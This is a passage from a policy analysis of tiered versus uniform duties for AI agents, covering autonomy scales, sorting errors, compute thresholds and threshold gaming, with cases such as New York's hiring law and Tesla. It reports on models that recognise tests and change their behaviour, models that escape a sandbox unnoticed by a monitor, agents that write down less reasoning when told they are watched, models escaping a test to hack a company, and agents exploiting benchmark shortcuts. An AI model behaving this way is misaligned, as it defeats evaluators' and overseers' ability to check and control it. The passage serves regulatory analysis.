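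*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, on a scale from C1 to C5. This sets an upper limit on its permitted autonomy, from A1 to A5, so a C3 agent can have no more than A3. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. An agent that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

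| Level | What the person does | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Calls the agent for each task | Carry out one limited task |
| A2 | Gives instructions and acts on the advice | Recommend |
| A3 | Supervises | Carry out a series of steps, with approval, a way to reverse them or another safeguard |
| A4 | Sets goals and limits in advance | Carry out open-ended work, including irreversible actions |
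| A5 | Sets policies | Make and carry out decisions alone within those policies |

Zheng and colleagues give two examples from ExxonMobil. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can work at A4 but is only allowed to work at A3, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company keeps it at A2 because mistakes could endanger people and checking its advice often requires an engineer's judgment.

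The weak point is the question about acceptable risk. ExxonMobil answers it with its existing questionnaire and trained advisers, but the paper tells other companies to use their own process, so two companies could give the same payment agent different levels. The agent would need A4 to pay suppliers on its own, unless the reviewers thought a spending limit was enough of a safeguard for A3.

### The payment agent under both designs

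Suppose lawmakers adopt a common minimum and add stricter duties for agents that move money unsupervised. The payment agent's duties might then be:

- **Responsible party:** the software company registers as the provider, and the retailer names a manager who answers for the agent.
- **Logs:** the agent records each payment, the invoice behind it and any approval.
- **Stopping:** the retailer can cut off its access to the bank at once.
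- **Incidents:** the retailer reports serious wrong payments to the provider and a regulator.
- **Stricter duties:** the provider tests the agent on forged invoices before selling it, an outside body checks the results, and the retailer monitors it continuously.

The drafting assistant would have only the first four duties. If the retailer later let it pay invoices, someone would have to notice the change and apply the stricter ones.

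If the tiers belong to actions, the same agent's duties might look like this instead:

| Action | Duty |
|---|---|
| Reading an invoice and matching it to an order | Log it |
| Paying a known supplier up to £100 | Log it and stay within a daily limit |
| Paying a known supplier more than £100 | Get one person's approval |
| Paying a new account, or changing a supplier's bank details | Have one person confirm the details with the supplier and another approve the change |
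| Raising its own limits or deleting its logs | Never do it |

Adding stricter duties to a common minimum directs human attention to where it is most useful. If a clerk spends two minutes on each of 100,000 payments a year, approving them all takes more than 3,300 hours. Approving only those above £100 takes about 330 hours if they make up a tenth of the total. If the drafting assistant were later able to make payments, the same rules would apply to it without anyone reclassifying it.

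Rules for actions can't replace the duties on the agent, though, because an agent could follow them and still misread invoices. That is a reason to test it before release. The rules also suit the hiring recommender less well, because ranking people may look like advice rather than an action. X0PA, a recruitment software company in Singapore's case studies, requires a person to approve shortlists and final selections, but that person may still miss applicants who were ranked too low.

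### When harmless steps add up

Approving actions one at a time can miss harm that adds up across them. A payment agent with a £100 limit can spend £99,000 without asking anyone by making 1,000 payments of £99. Similarly, AEPD describes attackers who extract confidential information through a series of questions whose answers seem safe individually but together reveal the secret.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging the whole path of an agent's actions. Software continually compares a running value for the path with a budget the organisation sets. It also logs its decisions and the policy version in force, so an investigator can later see why it allowed a step.

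The simplest budget is a daily spending limit. If the limit is £5,000, the agent can make 50 payments of £99, and the software stops the 51st. This works because payments can be added up, but a leak can result from combining actions that are harmless separately. An agent may be allowed to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to a stranger. A rule about sequences could deal with this by requiring approval for any email the agent sends after it has opened the customer list.

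The rule of 2 is a cruder solution to the same problem. It removes one of the abilities an attack needs, so nobody has to predict the exact sequence. This makes it easier to apply, but it also blocks many useful agents whose sequences would have been safe.

The same problem affects systems made of several agents. TrustX gives such a system the tier of its riskiest member, which would miss a danger that arises only when the agents are combined. Zheng and colleagues assess the system as a whole. Each part of ExxonMobil's data repair system is C3, but the system is C4 because together the parts can find a gap, work out its cause and fix it. Neither method covers harm that builds up across different companies' agents.

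### Will the minimum grow, or become the ceiling?

A minimum of four cheap duties may grow. *The Integrator Advantage* calls its list for small companies minimal, but it has 14 items, each reasonable on its own, including a purpose statement, two kinds of classification and a procedure for changing prompts. Singapore's IMDA also expanded its framework between January and May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, adding risk factors, advice on managing changes and ways to check on human approvers. The framework is voluntary, so these additions placed little burden on companies, but a binding minimum could expand in the same way after each well-publicised accident.

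One way to limit this is to test every proposed addition to the minimum on the least dangerous agent. On the earlier figures, a drafting assistant that writes 5,000 emails a year creates £500 of risk, at 10p per email. A minimum that cost £1,000 a year would therefore cost more than all the harm it could prevent. Any duty that fails this test belongs in the stricter set.

The opposite worry is that companies will treat the minimum as all they need to do. A retailer could have perfect logs, a named manager and a working off switch, and still let its agent pay anyone who emails new bank details. There is little direct evidence of how likely this is, because most of these schemes are new and voluntary. The law could reduce the risk by stating that meeting the minimum is no defence to a claim of carelessness. The retailer would still have to take reasonable precautions, and if it didn't, its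 logs would help a supplier whose payment went to the wrong account prove it.

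## Can agents be sorted into the right tier?

Unless every agent has the same duties, someone has to assign each agent to a tier, and they can make two kinds of mistake. They could give the payment agent light duties, so that nobody tests how it handles forged invoices before it receives one. Or they could give the file sorter strict duties, so that its provider has to pay an outside body to test software that only moves copies of files. If a regulator lowers the threshold for strict duties, those duties will cover more of the dangerous agents, but also more of the harmless ones.

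### How accurate does sorting have to be?

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 agents on the market are dangerous, and sorting catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would then miss 100 dangerous agents and wrongly flag 950 others. These rates are invented to illustrate the trade-off between the two errors.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict duties | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
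| Light duties | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sorting correctly classified about nine in ten harmless agents, but harmless agents are so much more common than harmful ones that they still make up about 70% of the agents with strict duties. A regulator could therefore sort agents fairly well and still get justified complaints from hundreds of providers.

Let c be the cost of strict duties per agent, and h the harm they prevent per dangerous agent. The net benefit of each policy is then:

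- **No strict duties:** 0
- **Tiers:** 400h − 1,350c
- **Strict duties for all:** 500h − 10,000c

Tiers are better than having no strict duties when the harm the duties prevent per dangerous agent (h) is more than about 3.4 times their cost per agent (c). Applying strict duties to all agents is better than tiers only when h exceeds 86.5c, because it means covering 8,650 more agents to catch the last 100 dangerous ones. If strict duties cost £10,000 per agent, tiers are the best of the three policies when the duties prevent between about £34,000 and £865,000 of harm per dangerous agent.

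That range is wide for a system that misses one dangerous agent in five, so imperfect sorting is a weaker objection to tiers than it first seems. But h is an average, and the comparison with strict duties for all depends only on the agents that sorting misses. One of those agents can reverse the result. Suppose strict duties would prevent £50,000 of harm from each of 99 missed agents and £100 million from the last one. Applying strict duties to every agent would then prevent about £105 million more harm at an extra cost of £86.5 million.

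The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees which 500 agents are dangerous. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that the idea of risk always involves judgments about whose interests matter most. A regulator who counted only financial losses might accept the hiring recommender in the light tier, and better measurement would not change their mind.

### Scales that disagree

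Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that AI research has no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy. The existing scales don't measure quite the same thing. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance, while Feng and colleagues treat it as a choice the developer makes. A very capable agent that has to ask before each step scores high on Lassiter and Bent's definition and low on Feng and colleagues'.

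The hiring recommender and the payment agent would probably land at these levels on four of the scales:

| Scale | Hiring recommender | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 0 to 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 4 (approver) | 5 (observer), if the retailer can only watch it and switch it off |
| The British regulators' spectrum, five named levels | Second (assistant) | Third (operator) |
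| ExxonMobil's permitted autonomy, A1 to A5 | A3 | A4 |

All four scales rank the payment agent above the hiring recommender. But if a law imposed strict duties from level 4 upwards, it would cover both agents under Feng and colleagues' scale, neither under the British scale, and only the payment agent under the other two.

The scales disagree about the hiring recommender because it does all the ranking and the recruiter only signs off. That arrangement fits Feng and colleagues' description of an approver. The British scale gives more weight to who decides whether an action goes ahead, so it classifies the same agent as an assistant. A legislature could avoid this confusion by writing one scale into law, but it would still have to decide whether the agent's share of the work or the recruiter's final say matters more.

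Better tests would help only if they measured the right thing, and many available tests measure skill. One example in Lassiter and Bent's survey is the Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, deducts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use a tool. If the payment agent and the file sorter each use the right tool 99 times in 100 and misuse one once, both score 0.98, but the payment agent's mistake could cost £20,000 and the file sorter's about 10p.

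Even the skill scores may be unreliable. The survey cites Kapoor and colleagues, who found that agents often exploit shortcuts to score well on benchmarks and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this.

### Firms that classify themselves

Many schemes leave the sorting to the company that makes or uses the agent. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the EU's exemption for minor tasks, and under China's draft standard, developers and operators grade their own applications. Some companies will deliberately grade themselves leniently, and honest ones will make mistakes.

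An honest provider knows its software but may know little about the people the software affects. The company that sells the hiring recommender can measure how often the product crashes, but it may never learn how many disabled applicants its customers turned away. Deployers, in turn, may misunderstand the agent itself. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure what the agents could do, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A manager with the same confusion could fill in a form about human oversight honestly but incorrectly.

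Officials are not necessarily more consistent. Fry notes that food safety regulators in different EU countries measure and evaluate risk in considerably different ways, although they work under the same rules. National authorities will also enforce much of the AI Act, so one might accept a provider's claim to the exemption that another would reject.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, relies on developers to judge their own risks, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the claims. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, one of the choices California has to make as it puts the law into practice is which companies the law should cover.

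### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

A regulator can avoid much of this judgment by sorting on a number that is easy to check. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the computing power used to train a model, with a main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the finished model might do.

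But developers now need less computing power to reach the same capability. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of them had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it doesn't limit the speed of its own research.

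Since "most" does not mean "all", Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure. If so, the threshold catches the most powerful models and misses some that are only slightly behind. That error would be tolerable if it stayed the same size, but it is likely to grow. Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third. A model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then take 10²⁶, and another improvement of the same size would put an equally capable model well below the threshold.

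One fix is to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic has urged since June 2026. The EU already presumes that a model above that level poses systemic risk. But the technology investor David Sacks warned that a bill Anthropic drafted for the US Congress with the lower threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ will miss more capable models, while one of 10²⁵ will cover more small companies as their budgets grow.

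#### Would another number work better?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training (lower is better). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

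Four older OpenAI models show how badly sorting agents into tiers could go wrong. The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that applied strict duties to models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model. It also would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o1, although o1 scored 15.5 points higher.

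Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including capability after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures should catch more dangerous models, but it will also flag more harmless ones if any single measure is enough to trigger strict duties.

These numbers all describe models, which seriously limits their use for sorting agents. The file sorter and the payment agent could run on the same model, with the same training compute, loss and capability score, even though one has access to copies of documents and the other to a bank account. Compute can help regulators decide which developers should have duties for their models, but not which of these two agents needs an outside test.

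### Agents that suspect a test

Testing the agent itself should be more accurate, since it shows what the agent does with its actual tools. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates depend on such tests. But a test is misleading if the agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, and the newest models often suspect this.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models before release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without changing its behavior, so the figure shows that test results could be misleading, but not by how much.

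Anthropic's audit of the same model comes closer to measuring the effect. According to cheema's forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator looked at the model's internal activity and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

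A regulator needs to know whether agents act more or less cautiously when they suspect they are being tested. Suppose the payment agent asks for approval of 45 out of 50 odd-looking invoices during a test, but only 20 out of 50 at work. The test would put it in too light a tier. If such suspicion cut the share of dangerous agents that sorting catches from 80% to 60%, the number missed would double to 200, and strict duties for all would become better than tiers at about 44c instead of 86.5c.

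#### Monitors as a reason for a lighter tier

A company might argue that its agent belongs in a lighter tier because another AI system monitors it and can block harmful actions. This argument is about net risk and depends on the monitor continuing to work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

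In one experiment, researchers asked models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A payment agent in ordinary use would probably be much less likely to attempt anything like this.

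Reading the model's reasoning may not make up the difference. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But a monitor's record with one model is weak evidence of how well it will work with the next. If a retailer got a lighter tier because of its monitor, it should have to test the monitor again when it moves its payment agent to a new model.

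### Agents that change after release

Even a correct classification can go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet together with its tools, so their profile describes that combination and would need updating if someone added a tool or took one away. The file sorter could change in several ways after its release:

- Its users give it the original files, so a mistake can destroy the only copy of a document.
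- Its users connect it to email, so it can send confidential documents to strangers.
- Its provider replaces the underlying model, and the error rate goes up or down.
- It starts keeping notes from one night to the next, so a bad rule it wrote on Monday can misfile documents all week.

The provider may not hear about the changes its users make, and a bad rule can arise without anyone choosing it. An agent's autonomy can change in the same way, since experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approvals more often than new users do.

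Small changes like these can make the sorting much less accurate even if nobody makes a new mistake. Suppose that within a year of release, new tools and permissions make 2% of the 9,500 harmless agents dangerous. Of these 190 agents, 19 are already under strict duties because they were wrongly flagged as dangerous, and the other 171 are in the light tier. The number of dangerous agents with light duties rises from 100 to 271, and the share of dangerous agents under strict duties falls from 80% to 61%.

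Sorting agents at release can also be too late, because they can cause harm before then. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

### Reclassification, outside review and a strict default

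Supporters of tiers can reply that the law should require a new classification when an agent changes. The AI Act already has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which, as Fry explains, must pass the conformity assessment again after a substantial change. But an agent in the lowest tier has no assessment to repeat, so somebody first has to notice that it no longer belongs there.

The number of reviews depends on which changes trigger one. If each of the 10,000 agents changed twice a month and every change needed a review, there would be 240,000 reviews a year. It would be more practical to review only a short list of changes, such as gaining a tool that can spend money or delete data, getting access to a new kind of sensitive information, or losing an approval step. If one change in 50 were on the list, there would be 4,800 reviews a year. The deployer would have to report many of these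 changes, since it often makes them. Rules attached to actions would reduce the burden further, since they don't require agents to be reclassified.

Outside review is a better way to correct companies' mistakes in assessing themselves. Australia's banking regulator uses a mild form of it. In Fry's account, business managers assess their own risks, independent specialists challenge those assessments, and a separate independent review each year confirms that the firm is following its risk framework. A software company could copy this, but a start-up with six employees has nobody independent on staff and would need an outsider.

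Outside reviewers would also let regulators measure how well sorting works. If reviewers examined a random tenth of the 8,650 agents in the light tier, they should find about ten of the 100 dangerous ones. This would prevent little harm directly, because about 90 would remain undiscovered. But the regulator could then estimate how many dangerous agents it was missing, which it can't do from company forms.

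Reviewers need enough access to see how an agent behaves outside a formal test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who can test unreleased models and have access similar to an employee's. This should help with models that recognise tests, since reviewers could compare test results with records of ordinary work. But there may not be enough qualified people to review thousands of agents this way. The most advanced models are far fewer, and Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate even those.

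The remaining option is to apply strict duties to any agent whose tier is in doubt. The EU's exemption for minor tasks already works this way, since the provider has to justify it. This makes the party that knows most about the agent responsible for resolving the doubt.

Suppose a strict default raised the share of dangerous agents caught from 80% to 95%, but also raised the share of harmless agents wrongly flagged from 10% to 30%. Strict duties would then apply to 3,325 agents, 1,975 more than before, and the number of dangerous agents missed would fall from 100 to 25. The extra cost is justified if catching a dangerous agent prevents harm (h) worth more than about 26 times the cost of strict duties per agent (c). If those duties cost £10,000 per agent, the harm prevented must be at least £263,000 for each additional dangerous agent caught.

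A regulator could therefore base an agent's default duties on the worst harm it could do. If nobody is sure how often the payment agent will go wrong, its access to a company's whole bank balance is a good reason to start with strict duties. The file sorter could start with lighter duties, even if its error rate is just as uncertain, until someone gives it access to the original files.

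## Do firms change their agents or their paperwork to reach a lighter tier?

If strict duties cost the payment agent's provider £10,000 a year, the provider will want a cheaper way to move the agent into the light tier. It could make the agent safer, for instance with a spending cap the agent can't exceed, or it could add an approval button that a clerk will press without looking. The button will probably be cheaper, so the provider has a reason to choose it if the regulator accepts either.

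Adding the button is threshold gaming, which means changing a product, its description or its paperwork to land in a lighter tier without lowering the risk. A provider that cares only about money will do it when:

cost of the change + chance of detection × penalty < cost of the strict duties

Suppose the button costs £1,000 and the regulator catches one such provider in 20. A £50,000 penalty then adds £2,500 to the expected cost of gaming, so gaming still saves the provider £6,500. The penalty would have to reach £180,000 before gaming stopped saving money. If the regulator caught one in four, that threshold would fall to £36,000.

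There are three obvious ways to game a threshold for agents:

- **Nominal approval:** a person signs off on whatever the agent proposes.
- **Splitting:** the provider divides one agent into several that each stay below the threshold. If strict duties started at payments of £50,000 a month, an agent that pays £200,000 could become five that pay £40,000 each.
- **Disclaimers:** the terms of use forbid the high-risk purpose, although the provider knows that customers buy the product for it.

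The spending cap also gets the agent into a lighter tier, but tiers are meant to encourage changes like that. On the earlier figures, a firm cap of £100 would cut the payment agent's risk from £2 per payment to 1p at most. Splitting one large agent into five small ones with separate logins is harder to judge. It may be a little safer, because a hacker who takes over one agent can't use the others.

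### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

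An employer could therefore move the hiring recommender out of the law's scope without changing the software. The employer needs an audit if the agent's score counts for 60% of the decision and the recruiter's rating for 40%, but probably doesn't if each counts for 50%. Applicants can't see these weights, and the recruiter may not follow them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

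The study can't establish mass evasion, though the results look like it. An employer with no published audit may not use a covered tool, or may have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, an outsider can't tell an honest employer from an evasive one, a problem the researchers call "null compliance." The sample also came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old.

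There is better evidence that employers published audits selectively. US regulators often treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times another's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Keeping a bad result private could be cheaper, because the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

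One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That changes how the company hires and not just its paperwork, so it isn't gaming. Whether applicants are better off depends on how biased the company's recruiters are, which nobody has to audit.

The State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency also relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. These figures provide little information about employers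 that had decided the law didn't cover them, because the agency only checked companies that had published audits.

### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The easiest way around this is to have a person make the final decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that systems which supplement human judgment appear to escape the rule, and that the rule's predecessor was a "dead letter". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) lists Argentina, Kenya and South Africa among the countries that also ban solely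 automated decisions by default.

The EU's highest court made Article 22 harder to avoid in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells banks a score predicting whether a person will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA explained its methods in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its clients made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges warned that companies could circumvent the rule if the law treated such a score as only a preparatory step.

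The same reasoning could apply to the hiring recommender. If recruiters reject nearly everyone it ranks low, its ranking may count as the decision, regardless of who signs off. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) called the ruling ground-breaking for decisions based on AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company can meet the AI Act's human oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

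The ruling may have changed paperwork more than lending. SCHUFA said its scores were important but not usually decisive alone, so most clients could keep using them without changing their processes. *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* (Hoffmann, 2023) suggested that credit agencies might add a contract term forbidding clients to treat the score as the decisive factor. The term would be only a disclaimer if a bank signed it and went on refusing the same people. But if the bank also started considering applicants' income, some people with poor scores would have a chance to show that they could repay.

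German courts disagree about who must prove whether a credit score determined a decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that a court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive, left SCHUFA to prove otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted specific proof that the score had determined the decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* says it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a person really made a decision. Few claimants could therefore supply the proof these higher courts wanted, so the burden of proof may matter more in practice than the wording of the test.

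PayTechLaw advises companies that want to avoid Article 22 to show that the score plays only a supporting role, which may include documenting human involvement. This is sensible legal advice, but a signed form looks much the same whether the person spent ten minutes or ten seconds on the case.

Companies in Britain now have less reason to pretend that a person makes their automated decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that most decisions without meaningful human involvement are now legal there by default, with exceptions for sensitive data. The company must tell people about these decisions and let them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Critics still expect token human involvement, because it would let companies skip these safeguards.

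### Tesla and Level 2

In late 2020, Tesla was selling a package called "Full Self-Driving". It told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the package's city driving feature was Level 2 on the driving scale, which means the driver must supervise at all times. The state's rules for autonomous cars start at Level 3, so Tesla didn't need a permit to test the feature and didn't have to report how often drivers took over.

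Tesla's answer to the regulator was defensible because the company did tell drivers to keep watching. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reports that the system is still Level 2 and that the driver remains responsible at all times. The level is the same whether owners who use it for 95% of their trips watch carefully or hardly at all.

Tesla has changed the name of its driving system more than its automation level. It now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany called the old name misleading, but still calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the US (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). The European name is more accurate and might make some drivers more attentive, but it doesn't improve the software's driving.

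If a law based safety obligations on autonomy levels, a provider could likewise get its agent classified at a lower level just by instructing users to supervise it.

### How banks respond to thresholds

Banks offer a cleaner test because they publish their size. In the United States, banks with more than $10 billion in assets face extra consumer supervision and limits on their debit card fees. Economists can look for "bunching" just below that threshold by counting the banks of each size and comparing the numbers near the threshold with a smooth curve fitted to the rest. If the curve predicted 20 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion and there were 30, about ten would probably be holding back their growth.

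The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* reports that some banks cluster below regulatory size thresholds, while others restructure or grow through mergers. It cites research finding that crossing a $50 billion threshold raised a bank's compliance costs by about $4.16 million a year and that banks near the line grew more slowly. The Center is arguing against fixed thresholds, so it has reason to stress their drawbacks. Clustering also doesn't show that banks are gaming the rules, because a bank that stops growing at $9.9 billion to stay under a $10 billion threshold is smaller than it would have been, and its failure would probably do less damage.

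Splitting a business to stay under a threshold is closer to gaming the rule. Financial technology companies can spread their customers' deposits across several small partner banks, so that none exceeds $10 billion and all keep the higher card fees. The customers and the service are the same as they would be at one large bank. The Center concedes that the practice has had benefits, including cheap accounts for people who couldn't afford traditional banks.

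The Basel I accord of 1988 is an older example, and it set capital requirements by risk instead of size. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, so a £100 million business loan required £8 million. A promise to lend the same amount later required £4 million if it lasted more than a year, but nothing if it lasted a year or less. Banks responded by selling renewable 364-day commitments. This was partly gaming, though the shorter term also let a bank end its commitment to a failing customer sooner.

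Basel I also gave nearly all business loans the same weight, so a bank could sell its safest loans and keep the riskier ones without needing more capital per pound lent. In the early 1990s, American banks moved money from business loans into government bonds, which had a weight of zero. A recession was also reducing demand for loans, so the accord doesn't explain the whole shift.

Banks respond to thresholds, even when the threshold is a published number. Autonomy is much easier to misdescribe than assets, so providers of agents would have more room than banks to game a threshold. This evidence doesn't show what share of them would do so.

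### What gaming does to the calculation

In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, sorting put 400 of the 500 dangerous agents under strict duties, along with 950 harmless ones. Suppose providers move 200 of those 400 into the light tier without making them safer. As before, h is the harm that strict duties prevent per dangerous agent, and c is their cost per agent.

| | No gaming | Half of the 400 escape |
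|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agents under strict duties | 400 | 200 |
| Dangerous agents under light duties | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless agents under strict duties | 950 | 950 |
| Net benefit of tiers | 400h − 1,350c | 200h − 1,150c |
| Tiers beat no strict duties when | h > 3.4c | h > 5.75c |
| Strict duties for all beat tiers when | h > 86.5c | h > 29.5c |

If strict duties cost £10,000 per agent and firms game the tiers, tiers are the best policy only when the duties prevent between £57,500 and £295,000 of harm per dangerous agent. Without gaming, the upper limit was £865,000. The figure of one half is a guess, and a fairly pessimistic one, but tiers are still the best choice over a wide range.

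The result also depends on how many of the 200 agents escaped the strict duties by becoming safer. Suppose 100 of the providers removed the danger by redesigning their agents, for less than the strict duties would have cost. Tiers would then prevent the harm from 300 dangerous agents, 200 through duties and 100 through redesign, and strict duties for all would be better only above about 44c. Under uniform duties, a provider has no lighter tier to reach, so it has less reason to redesign its agent, although it may still do so to avoid liability.

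### Uniform rules can be gamed too

Local Law 144 imposes the same duties on every covered tool, so employers who want to avoid them argue that their tool isn't covered. A uniform law for agents would similarly encourage providers to argue that their products aren't agents. If the law used Anthropic's stricter definition, a provider could make its product call tools in a fixed order and describe it as a workflow. The British approach mostly avoids this problem because it regulates conduct.

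Companies can also comply with a uniform rule without reducing the risk. New York City's guidance for Local Law 144 appears to let auditors merge results from different jobs and even different employers, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the first, the software selects 50 men and 30 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. For the second, it selects 30 men and 50 women. The merged results show 80 men and 80 women selected, a ratio of 1, so the audit shows no disparity even though the software favors men for one job and women for the other.

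Suppose strict duties covered all 10,000 agents, but the providers of 100 dangerous ones paid for the paperwork without changing their agents. The policy would then prevent 400h of harm instead of 500h. It would again be better than tiers that lose 200 dangerous agents to gaming only if h were above about 44c, instead of 29.5c.

Tiers probably attract more gaming than uniform rules, because a provider that gets into the light tier saves the whole cost of the strict duties, while one that complies with uniform rules only on paper still pays for the paperwork. A fair comparison has to count both kinds of gaming.

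### Bands, tests and menus

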